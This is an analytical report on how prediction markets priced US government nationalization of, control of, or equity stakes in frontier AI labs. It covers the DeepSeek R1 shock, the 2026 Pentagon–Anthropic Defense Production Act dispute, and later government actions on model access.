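DeepSeek's R1 matched or beat some of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to the Georgetown research center CSET's newsletter, *Worth Knowing*. Nvidia's stock fell about 17% in one day, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes US AI policy swinging within a single week from extreme confidence to "creeping self-doubt".

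Aschenbrenner had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (part IV, "The Project") that fear of Chinese competition would produce a government AI project. He argued that officials would come to see AI as a decisive military technology and China as a serious competitor for it. The comparison of DeepSeek's release to Sputnik also suggests a government response, since the Soviet satellite led the United States to create NASA.

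### Prices in the weeks around R1

Manifold showed the following prices three days before R1's release, eleven days after it, and about five weeks after it.

| Event | January 17, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | February 23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top US lab nationalized by 2030 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| OpenAI nationalized, or the DPA applied to it, by mid-2030 | 32% | 31% | 31% |
| US or UK nationalizes any frontier lab by 2035 | 44% | 44% | 45% |

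The middle reading came four days after Nvidia's fall, when alarm about DeepSeek was near its height. A sharp rise in the odds should have been visible then, unless it had already reversed or traders were slow to react. Three readings can't rule out a brief spike, but five weeks after the release, none of these prices had risen by more than one point.

Other forecasts have readings further apart, with R1's release somewhere in between.

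| Event | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Government AGI project before 2029 (Manifold) | 40%, December 16, 2024 | 35%, January 31, 2025 |
| Government control of OpenAI before 2030 (Manifold) | 37%, November 30, 2024 | 30%, April 13, 2025 |
| Soft nationalization of any AI company by 2030 (Manifold) | 78%, January 3, 2025 | 78%, June 26, 2025 |
| Hard nationalization of any AI company by 2030 (Manifold) | 45%, January 3, 2025 | 47%, June 26, 2025 |
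| Government project builds the first AGI (Metaculus) | 10%, October 2024 | 11%, July 2025 |

The first row comes from Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, which had more traders than most markets and has extremely strict criteria. It resolves yes only if at least 200 researchers move to a secure location, the project is mainly about national security, and the project spends a trillion dollars on computing before the market closes. At Levin and Maas's figure of $80 billion a year for a modern Manhattan Project, spending a trillion dollars would take more than twelve years.

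Between the two readings, the number of traders rose from 38 to 42 and almost 1,500 mana was traded, so people were paying some attention. The six weeks that passed explain only about one point of the five-point fall. DeepSeek might explain some of the rest, because a cheap model that rivals expensive ones makes a trillion-dollar computing cluster look less necessary. But the fall may just be an overdue correction, since 40% was very high for such a demanding event and one trader had bet against it before R1 because of the trillion-dollar condition.

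Traders also came to see government control of OpenAI as less likely. The price fell from 37% two months before R1's release to 30% three months after it. At a constant yearly risk, the shorter time to the deadline would have lowered it only to about 35%. This market is the best evidence against a large, lasting DeepSeek effect because it had 67 traders by November 2024 and had already reacted to news, jumping 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essays that June.

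The small rise in the odds of hard nationalization is less informative. Only one more person had traded by June 2025, and the market's creator had meanwhile changed "any company" to "any frontier AI company", so the two prices may be forecasts of slightly different events.

Only the Metaculus forecasts in the table include a reading from before the commission's call. Nine months later, after both the call and R1's release, the forecast that a government project would build the first AGI was one point higher. The forecast for a for-profit corporation rose from 89% to 90% over the same period. Both changes are too small to mean much.

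Two other Metaculus questions don't show how DeepSeek's release affected the odds. The one on government control of an AI company opened only after the DeepSeek scare had passed. DeepSeek may have moved the median launch date on Anthony's question about a Manhattan or Apollo project earlier, but confirming that would require a forecast from before R1.

### The market on Congress

Soon after the commission's call, a Manifold user opened the market *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. It would resolve Yes if Congress passed legislation by June 30, 2025 that specifically funded a large, coordinated AI program comparable to the Manhattan Project, as the commission had proposed.

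The market's original rules gave no dollar amount. That became a problem on January 21, the day after R1's release, when OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House. They planned to spend $100 billion on AI data centers that year and $400 billion more over the next four years, though Transformer's *Unravelling the Stargate spin* pointed out that this mostly built on existing plans. Some traders wondered whether Congress would add public money. One decided that the president's involvement was "just for PR" and sold 465 mana of Yes shares.

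Another trader asked about a much smaller case, a $100 million Pentagon contract with OpenAI for "AGI-like capabilities", funded through the annual spending bill. The creator first thought that might be reasonable, then set the minimum at $50 billion to $100 billion or more, at least 500 times as much. That is more than the total cost of the original Manhattan Project, which the creator put at roughly $29 billion in today's money. Because the economy is much larger now, though, that range is close to the project's peak-year cost as a share of output.

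The same trader then pointed out that Congress had funded the Manhattan Project through the Army Corps of Engineers' budget, and that most members didn't know what the money was for. If Congress did the same for AI, the public might not find out for decades. The trader added that the Pentagon never passes its audits, so even a large sum could be hard to trace. On January 28, the creator ruled that the market would resolve according to what people knew around the time it closed.

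That was practical, but it meant that a program funded exactly like the Manhattan Project would probably have resolved the market to No. The price therefore reflected the chance of a public program, and traders who believed in a secret one had no reason to buy Yes unless they expected it to leak by June. Nobody in the comments proposed a way to detect a secret project. Such a project would probably leave some signs, such as leading researchers disappearing from public view or an unknown buyer acquiring tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, but these would not be congressional records, which the market relied on along with major news coverage.

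| Date of reading | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2025 | 32% | — |
| February 23, 2025 | 8% | — |
| April 10, 2025 | 8% | 10 |
| April 15, 2025 | 4% | 11 |
| May 24, 2025 | 5% | 13 |

The fall from 32% to 8% was by far the largest move in any of these markets in the weeks after R1, although the Sputnik talk would suggest a rise. The approaching deadline accounts for only about four points of the fall. The most likely explanation is that traders were late to account for the $50 billion minimum, which had already applied for nine days when the price was still 32%. The later fall from 8% to 4% took place over five days in which one new person joined and about 1,060 mana was traded, so it may reflect a single person's opinion.

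Congress approved no program of that size before the deadline, so the market should have resolved No. The closest it came was the tax and spending law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, according to APS News' *Congress passes reconciliation bill, with impacts for R&D* (2025). The law includes $150 million for AI models for science and engineering, according to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*. That amount is less than a third of one percent of the market's minimum, and Trump signed the law four days after the deadline.

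A single No doesn't prove that 32% was unreasonable, but the 8% seems much easier to defend. A Yes required Congress to agree within five months on at least $50 billion, the minimum set by the market's creator, for an idea that, as far as the market's traders knew, only an advisory commission had formally proposed.

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI for science. The order describes the AI race as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. Federal commitments had passed $5 billion by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). This is a tenth of what the Congress market required and about half of what the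 Carlini market on a public AI "Manhattan Project" requires. The mission's stated purpose is also scientific discovery rather than AGI.

### Why most of the odds stayed flat

The odds on some markets didn't move because nobody was trading. Total trading on Manifold's market on the first US lab to be nationalized was the same on all three dates in January and February, so its price couldn't have responded to any news between them. In the comments on the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one user asked about markets related to the commission's proposal. Another linked to one on Manifold and warned that it had "only small trading volume so far".

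Thin markets can also adjust slowly when people do trade. If R1 justified a ten-point rise and traders closed 17% of the gap each week, the rate Rasooly and Rozzi measured in such markets after random bets, the price would have risen by less than two points in the first week. Prices should respond faster to real news than to an unexplained random bet, since news gives traders a reason to look at the market. Still, a flat price over eleven days in a thin market is weak evidence that its traders thought R1 was unimportant.

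Low trading can't explain the two busier markets where the odds fell, but their traders may have already expected something like R1. DeepSeek had announced an early version, R1-Lite-Preview, in the same week as the commission's report. Sentinel reported at the time that the model appeared to rival OpenAI's o1, that DeepSeek planned to release the weights, and that Chinese companies might be less far behind than people thought. R1 evidently surprised Nvidia's investors in January, but people who bet on AGI projects probably follow AI more closely than the average investor.

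If that is right, any rise should have come in late November, when both pieces of news arrived. The 37% for control of OpenAI on November 30 could include such a rise, and the fall to 30% could be traders losing interest again. But there is no price from just before the commission's report, so the odds could equally have been falling steadily since the summer. The effect of the commission's call on Manifold's odds is unknown, and the Metaculus forecast suggests only that the call had no large, lasting effect there.

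Traders may also have thought that competition with China would lead the government to support private companies rather than take them over. There is some evidence for that view. Stargate was a private venture that the president endorsed, and even the commission wanted to pay the leading companies to do much of the work. R1 also came from a private company, so it gave little reason to favor state-run research. Participants in the 2025 expert workshop disagreed about whether competition would have this effect.

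Under this explanation, large government contracts might raise the odds of soft nationalization without changing the odds of hard nationalization, because companies that depend on government money are easier to control. One commenter on the commission's proposal argued this, expecting the government to provide a large part of the top labs' revenue. The odds of soft nationalization stayed at 78%, but too few people were trading for that to test the explanation. Nathan Young's rules also don't count government contracts, however large, as soft nationalization.

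People who wrote about a national AI project gave more weight to the trend than traders did. In July 2025, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* noted that the possibility of such a project had grown steadily. It estimated that a US project could carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. The estimate assumed funding and political support, so it is a measure of what the government could build and little evidence of whether it would try.

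Even a clear jump in the January prices would have been hard to attribute to DeepSeek. Trump took office the day R1 came out and revoked Biden's AI order within hours, and the Stargate announcement followed the next day. A trader who thought R1 made a state project more likely but the new president made one less likely might have left the price unchanged.

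## Odds during the 2026 Pentagon dispute and the talk of government stakes

In 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, talked openly about owning part of the leading AI companies, and forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The odds of a government stake in OpenAI more than doubled in a week in early June, the only large price move that clearly followed the news. By mid-July those odds were lower than before the rise.

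### Hegseth's ultimatum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use the company's software without its agreement.

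The dispute was over two restrictions in Anthropic's contract, which barred the military from using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to both, but in January Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use." Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

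The two threats are hard to reconcile, as Rozenshtein notes. Calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that the military shouldn't depend on Claude, while a DPA order implies that the military needs it. A forecaster should probably have treated the threats as alternatives, since a Pentagon that had just banned Claude would have less reason to compel Anthropic to supply it.

### What the DPA could compel

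The strength of Hegseth's legal position depends on whether he wanted Claude as it was, without the contract's restrictions, or wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to remove its built-in safety limits.

On the first demand, the government could argue that it was asking for an existing product, because it wanted to change only the terms, not the model. A company can normally refuse a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. The government could also rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells, so Claude without them is a product it doesn't offer to anyone.

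The government has a slightly better case. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably makes the government's argument the stronger one.

If a court saw unrestricted Claude as a new product, the government's position would be weaker. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that the Defense Production Act can force companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, replies that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and didn't. The regulations also let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court had also recently struck down most of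 President Trump's emergency tariffs under the major questions doctrine, which makes courts skeptical when officials claim vast powers under vague laws.

Retraining would be even harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, ruling that the FBI wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general procedural law. The DPA does give the president some power to compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position.

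Anthropic could also argue that an order to retrain its model violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to express values it rejects. That argument depends on whether training counts as expression, which courts haven't settled. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* thought that demanding either new terms or a new model would be "without precedent" in the act's history.

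These legal doubts matter less to a forecast than they might seem to, because a market on whether the government uses the DPA usually depends on whether officials issue an order, even if they later lose in court. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because the act carries criminal penalties, and to ask immediately for a restraining order, which a court might grant within days. A DPA order could therefore settle a market as Yes and be suspended a week later.

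The government can also get its way by threatening to use the DPA, without issuing an order. If Anthropic had given in that Friday, Hegseth would have gotten what he wanted, and a market on DPA use would have resolved No. The odds of a DPA order are therefore lower than the odds that the government uses the DPA to get its way, whether by order or by threat.

### The Manifold market on the dispute

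Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) was open by February 23, the day before the meeting. It had separate Yes-or-No options, most due to resolve by July 1.

| Option | March 7 (65 traders) | March 25 (68 traders) |
|---|---|---|
| Government uses the DPA to compel Anthropic | 13% | 13% |
| Anthropic agrees to "all lawful use" | 7% | 12% |
| Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Resolved Yes | 97%, after reopening |
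| Another company's language model is in use on classified networks | 97% | 97% |
| More than 10 employees say publicly that they are leaving over the dispute | 3% | 3% |
| Pentagon cancels Anthropic's contract | Resolved Yes | Resolved Yes |
| Trump comments publicly by March 15 | Resolved Yes | Resolved Yes |

The market's creator added the option about Trump to test how serious the DPA threat was. The creator reasoned that an order would need the president's interest, so it was unlikely if he never mentioned the dispute. Trump had commented by March 7, but traders still gave an order only a 13% chance.

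That seems fair, because a public comment is weak evidence that a president is about to sign an order. The Pentagon had also already canceled the contract, and it had other suppliers. Most of the discussion under the market was about when a rival model would be available for classified work, and the market's creator found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service already had clearance. If the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models, it had less need to fight Anthropic in court over Claude.

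If anything, 13% was a little high by March 25. More than two weeks had passed without an order, and if the daily risk was constant, the shorter time left until July 1 should have lowered the price to about 11%. Traders had exchanged only about 100 mana across all the options since March 7, so most had probably stopped paying attention.

No DPA order against Anthropic had become public by July 1, so the DPA option should have resolved No. That single result isn't enough to judge whether 13% was too high, because events with a 13% chance fail to happen about seven times out of eight.

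The option on the supply-chain designation was harder to settle. On February 27, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the consequences were "effective immediately". The option was settled as Yes. Anthropic then said that the Pentagon had not formally adopted the designation. The creator admitted that the wording should have been clearer and asked Manifold's moderators to reopen the option. Manifold still showed it as settled on March 7, but a moderator had reopened it by March 25.

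Under the creator's stricter rule, the option would resolve Yes once someone reported that the Pentagon had filed the legal paperwork. A tweet or other public statement would not be enough, but a later court ruling against the designation would not change the resolution. Traders still priced the reopened option at 97%.

The same problem could easily arise with nationalization. A president might announce on social media that the government is taking over a lab, weeks before any agency has the legal authority to do it. Kalshi's contracts on government stakes would pay out on an announcement, but traders under this Manifold rule would have to wait for the documents.

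Hegseth claimed that the designation barred any company doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, but Anthropic said it would only stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, an early-March review of prediction markets, explains that Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that at least two of the three have military contracts. If Hegseth was right, Anthropic might have lost the means to train frontier models.

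Traders in better-funded markets reacted within days. They cut their estimate of Anthropic's value at its stock market debut from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then raised it back a day or two later. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%. Traders gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving in court.

Prices fell when people feared the worst and recovered once they had read the law, which is roughly how a market should react to news. The episode also points to a risk that the nationalization markets don't cover, since the government could have ruined Anthropic as a frontier lab without owning it, running it or using the DPA.

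### Kalshi's control contract in March and April

The price of Kalshi's contract on government control of a private AI company or project before 2030 shows no sign of a similar reaction. PredictMarketCap recorded it at 37% on March 18, about three weeks after the ultimatum, and it was at 40% in June.

Octagon AI (2026) looked for causes of the nine-point fall on April 16 and the equal rise two days later, and found none. The nearest government actions were DPA decisions about energy on April 20, which came after both moves and had nothing to do with AI. With so few contracts traded, the swing was probably noise.

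The effect of the Pentagon's threat on this contract is hard to measure without a price from just before February 24. But Octagon AI's price history stays between 34% and 43%, and its June price is close to the starting one, so there was probably no large, lasting jump. That would make sense, because an order to supply Claude on new terms would leave Anthropic's managers in charge and probably wouldn't count as operational control, although it might make a later takeover easier to imagine.

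Octagon AI's own model also gave a 40% chance of control, but this adds little independent support for the market price. The accompanying explanation refers to "a future Trump administration" and the Biden campaign's plans, even though the same analysis covers April 2026. The model's estimate may well have started from the market price.

### Betting on any use of the DPA

On April 19, traders in Manifold's *Will the Defense Production Act be invoked in 2026?* put the chance at 23%. The market covers use of the act against any company, in any industry, for any purpose, so the 23% isn't specific to Hegseth's threat in the Anthropic dispute. An executive order or presidential determination counts if it delegates powers under the act to an agency or designates goods as national security priorities. A threat doesn't count, and a court defeat wouldn't reverse a Yes.

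The price was far too low, because the government had arguably already used the DPA. In a memorandum of February 13, President Trump relied on section 303 of the act to waive requirements for many defense supply chains, from shipbuilding to microelectronics (Federal Register, 2026). He signed it 11 days before Hegseth threatened Anthropic and more than two months before the 23% reading.

Under the market's general rule, any invocation of the act counts, and the two examples, delegating a power and designating goods, don't have to be the only kinds. A strict reader might still object that waiving a requirement does neither. On April 20, the day after the reading, Trump issued five more section 303 determinations, covering the electricity grid, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers*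 (2026).

The June order on munitions removes any reasonable doubt that the market's condition was met. In a determination of June 11, published in the Federal Register (2026), Trump found that weaknesses in the munitions industry might threaten national defense. He delegated authority under section 708 of the DPA to Hegseth, as Secretary of War, to arrange voluntary agreements with industry. Under the market's rule, a presidential determination that delegates DPA authority counts. Any dispute is settled by a consensus of credible sources, and Bloomberg's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reported that the president had "invoked" the act.

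So the market should resolve Yes, though the determination that settles it most clearly doesn't mention AI. It provides for voluntary agreements, whereas Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with compulsion. In July Trump delegated DPA authority again, this time over critical minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delegates Defense Production Act Authority* (2026).

Traders gave a 23% chance to something that had probably happened, but only six people had traded, for a total of 155 mana, worth about 16 cents. Anyone who checked the Federal Register could have bought Yes cheaply, but the profit would have been well under a dollar.

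The prices in the two DPA markets also make no sense together. If there was a 13% chance of an order against Anthropic by July and a 23% chance of any use of the act in 2026, then Anthropic accounted for more than half of the chance that the act would be used at all. In fact, the president had used it at least seven times by mid-June, never against an AI company. The Anthropic price came from a market with 68 traders and is much more credible. The 23% mainly suggests that traders hadn't researched the act.

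### Trump's June remarks on stakes

The odds of a government stake in an AI company were fairly low in May, and they moved for no obvious reason. The odds for Anthropic fell from 26% to 16% in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027* (2026). Prediction Hunt found the drop surprising because Anthropic had recently moved closer to the government. It had signed a partnership with the Energy Department, pledged $50 billion for US data centers, and let the Commerce Department evaluate its models before release.

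None of this gives the government any shares, though, so there was little reason for the odds to rise, but there was also no obvious reason for them to fall by ten points. They probably fell because so few people were trading. On May 18, Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* showed Polymarket's OpenAI contract at 13 cents, with $3,000 of liquidity and no trades in the previous 24 hours. In a market like that, one modest order can move the price several points.

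Prices moved much more in June, clearly in response to talk of government stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders had been arguing for partial public ownership of these companies. Trump joined him on Friday, June 5, telling reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that a partnership "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

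| Event by the end of 2026 | Before the remarks | After the remarks | Mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government stake in OpenAI (Polymarket) | 28%, June 1 | 70%, June 8 | 16%, July 14 |
| Government stake in Anthropic (Polymarket) | 23% | 41%, June 5 | 20%, July 14 |

Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports a similar jump for OpenAI, from 18% to 64% in three days. Its figures probably come from Kalshi, since the question it quotes matches the title of Kalshi's contract. If so, traders on two exchanges moved the odds by more than 40 points at about the same time, which a few stray orders are very unlikely to have caused.

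The remarks were also directly relevant because the president can negotiate a stake himself, he named the companies, and he and his officials had already negotiated one with Intel. It also makes sense that OpenAI's odds rose more than Anthropic's. Prediction Hunt counts OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who had come around to the idea, while Anthropic had spent the spring fighting with the Pentagon.

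The June 8 price of 70% looks much too high in retrospect, and arguably did at the time. Trump had said only that a stake was possible. For the contract to pay, his officials still had to agree on terms with OpenAI and announce a deal within seven months. By July 14 the price had fallen to 16%, and little of that drop was due to there being less time left. If the daily chance of a deal had stayed constant, a 70% chance on June 8 would still have been about 63% on July 14. Someone who bought No at 30 cents on June 8 could have sold it for about 84 cents on July 14, ignoring the spread and assuming enough buyers.

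Traders probably both overreacted to the remarks and learned in the following weeks that no deal was close. The June rise matched the direction of the news, but 70% turned out to be a poor estimate of how likely a stake was.

Trump's remarks should have had much less effect on forecasts of government control. Metaculus's 23% forecast that the government would control an AI company before 2029 dates from June 4, the day before he spoke, so it doesn't reflect his remarks or what happened to Anthropic a week later.

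### The order on Fable 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including noncitizens at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). In response, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

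This order was probably the government's most forceful action against an AI company in the first half of 2026, and it didn't involve the DPA. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government hasn't published the order. Anthropic called it an export controls directive based on "national security authorities". A trader who correctly foresaw that the government would coerce Anthropic before July 1, but bet on the DPA option, would therefore have lost.

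The restrictions were brief. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, and Fable 5 was available again before July 7. Anthropic was still working with officials on which other organizations, in the US and abroad, could use Mythos 5 through its partner program, Glasswing.

Most people wouldn't say that a ban like this order gives the government operational control of a company. Officials decided who could use Anthropic's most important products, which is part of running a company, but they didn't choose what it trained, replace its managers or take its revenue. Anthropic itself decided to shut out American users as well. Kalshi's one-sentence rule is vague enough that a trader could argue that the order does count as control, especially because the rule covers an AI "project" as well as a company.

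The order came closer to soft nationalization as Nathan Young's Manifold market defines it. One of his conditions is that the government must approve foreign customers in advance, and the arrangement for Mythos 5 looked a lot like that. But it would satisfy only his operations category, and the rules require two of the three. If the government had also demanded a permanent liaison with broad authority inside Anthropic in exchange for lifting the ban, the market could have resolved Yes.

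No price clearly moved because of the order. CoinRithm's June reading of that market was 78.6%, almost the same as 78% the previous September. Kalshi's control contract was at 40% in June, and Octagon AI lists no major move after April 18. Both June readings may be from before June 12, so they are weak evidence that traders ignored the order.

Polymarket's contract on a stake in Anthropic is a little more informative. The 24.5-cent fall on Accrue's mid-July display implies an earlier price of 44.5 cents. Displays like this usually show the change over a day, a week or a month, so the contract was probably at 44.5 cents on June 14 or later, after the order and slightly above the 41 cents of June 5. The ban apparently didn't deter traders from betting on a stake in Anthropic, and they seem to have lost confidence later for some other reason.

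In October 2025, eight months before the Fable order, Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that the government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI by the end of 2027. This is the forecast most relevant to the order. A one-time directive under export law is not a standing veto, but forecasters who thought the government lacked the power or the will to stop a deployment now have good reason to raise their estimates.

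### From July to December

OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Kalshi's contract on OpenAI would resolve Yes if the government announced that it was accepting the stake, but an offer alone isn't enough. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

It's unclear how traders reacted to the news. The OpenAI contract was at 16% on July 14, which would be surprisingly low if they had already heard about the offer, because a company that volunteers its shares removes one of the main obstacles to a deal. But Stan gives only the month, so the offer may have come later. Traders may instead have doubted the report.

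The denial could explain why Anthropic's odds fell from 44.5% to 20%, since both parties to any deal were saying there wasn't one. It should also have lowered the odds on Kalshi's contract on stakes in both companies, but those were still at an oddly high 21% on July 13.

Trump told *TIME* on September 28 that he would not nationalize the frontier labs. But when asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He said the government's 10% stake in Intel had made it about $60 billion. He had eaten dinner with Amodei the night before and spoke warmly of him, so the spring dispute had evidently eased.

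Trump's answer should lower the odds of hard nationalization, and by more for some questions than others. The deadline for Manifold's market on nationalizing a major lab is the start of 2029, when he will still be president, so a trader who takes him at his word should price it close to zero. Kalshi's control contract also covers most of 2029, when someone else will be in office. Trump could change his mind, and he might well order something that traders would call control but he wouldn't call nationalization.

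The next day, September 29, AI companies made voluntary commitments with Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The commitments give the government no shares in the companies and no say over who runs them. They also don't meet Young's conditions for soft nationalization, since the auditors work for the companies and nobody needs a license.

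The accord could lower the odds of government control if the companies keep their promises, because officials would have less reason to impose anything stronger. It could also raise the odds, since an auditor who found something alarming would give officials better evidence for stepping in than they had with Fable 5.

The mid-July prices for stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic came before the interview and the accord, so they can't show how traders responded to either. Neither lab was on Robinhood's list of possible government stakes around October, but Robinhood may have chosen to display only some of the companies.

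An old price can be adjusted for the time that has passed. If the chance of a government stake by the end of the year was 16% for OpenAI and 20% for Anthropic on July 14, and the risk stayed constant with no deal, the chance on December 5 would be a little under 3% for OpenAI and a little over 3% for Anthropic. OpenAI's offer and Trump's "I might" are reasons for a somewhat higher estimate, at least for OpenAI. The 70% from June was out of date within five weeks.

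## Why the questions give different odds

The odds range from about 4% to nearly 80% partly because forecasters were predicting different events. The deadlines also differ, some forecasts are conditional, and some prices come from only a few traders. Working out how each question would resolve if the government took certain actions shows how the events differ.

### Five cases

- Stake: the government acquires 5% of a company's ordinary shares, with no board seats and no veto.
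- Supply order: it uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company supply an existing model on terms the company had refused.
- Release ban: it forbids the company to release a finished model.
- Contract: it pays the company $10 billion to build AGI. The company agrees willingly and does the work, but the government decides when to start and stop, and gets the model.
- Late takeover: it buys the whole company and replaces the managers, a month after the company built the first AIR-10, the workshop's term for an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold.

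The table assumes that each case happens before the deadline and to a company the question covers, and that the contract produces the first AIR-10. "Unclear" means a reasonable person could argue for either answer.

| Question | Stake | Supply order | Release ban | Contract | Late takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any AI company or project (Metaculus) | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
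| Operational control (Kalshi) | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Any stake in a given company (Kalshi) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Control of OpenAI (Manifold) | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Functional control of Anthropic (Manifold) | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| OpenAI nationalized, or DPA applied (Manifold) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Soft nationalization (Manifold) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
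| Hard nationalization (Manifold) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public "Manhattan Project" (Manifold) | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government-led AIR-10 (workshop) | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A release ban would not clearly resolve any question in the table to Yes, although it is the closest of the five to what the government has done. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, two weeks after the June order that led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both labs, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

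Metaculus's question about a government veto over deployment comes closer, but it requires a "formal" veto, and OpenAI was complying with a request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had not published. Without seeing that framework, outsiders can hardly judge whether the power it creates is formal.

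Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* has the broadest definition of control. It covers the power to override the company's leadership on the "deployment of AI models". Taken literally, that includes the June order. But most people wouldn't call a two-week ban functionally seizing control, so the answer depends on whether you go by the title or the definition.

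It's unclear whether the supply order would count as control on Manifold's OpenAI market, because copying OpenAI's technology counts but using it under a contract doesn't. An order to let the Pentagon use a model on OpenAI's servers is more like contract use, and an order to hand over the weights is more like copying. On Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, a trader asked whether forcing Anthropic into a federal project would count. The creator leaned toward yes, since compulsion "sounds like direct managerial authority".

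A government stake could even count as a Manhattan Project. According to Morin (2026), the Financial Times reported around July 2 that OpenAI had proposed putting roughly 5% of the company into a fund modeled on Alaska's oil fund. That stake is worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The government would invest nothing if it received the shares as a gift, but if it bought new shares at that price, it would put more than four times the market's $10 billion minimum into an AI company, and a trader could argue that this is a public AI project. OpenAI's proposal was already public when Polymarket's traders priced a stake at 16% on July 14.

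Of the ten questions, only the workshop's would not count the late takeover. Participants were forecasting who would direct and acquire the first AIR-10 as it was built, so later events would not affect the answer.

The soft nationalization market has the highest odds, 78% in September 2025, even though a takeover is the only case here that would resolve it to yes. Loose criteria therefore can't fully explain the high price. Nathan Young's rules for the market require government control in two of three categories, which several modest measures could together satisfy. Required government approval of foreign customers, or of any customer contract above $10 million a year, would satisfy the operations category, so the controls on access since June may have brought the labs halfway to meeting the rules. But the price came from nine traders, some of whom may have been betting on the phrase "soft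 nationalization" more than on the rules.

### What happens when nobody can tell

How a market resolves unclear cases affects its price. Young's market on Manifold allows up to 30 extra days and then resolves No. Kalshi has more discretion, which it used after the 2026 Super Bowl. Traders had bet on whether Cardi B would perform, and she danced and mouthed lyrics in the background without a microphone. Polymarket settled its contract as Yes. Kalshi paid both sides the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, according to the law firm Steptoe.

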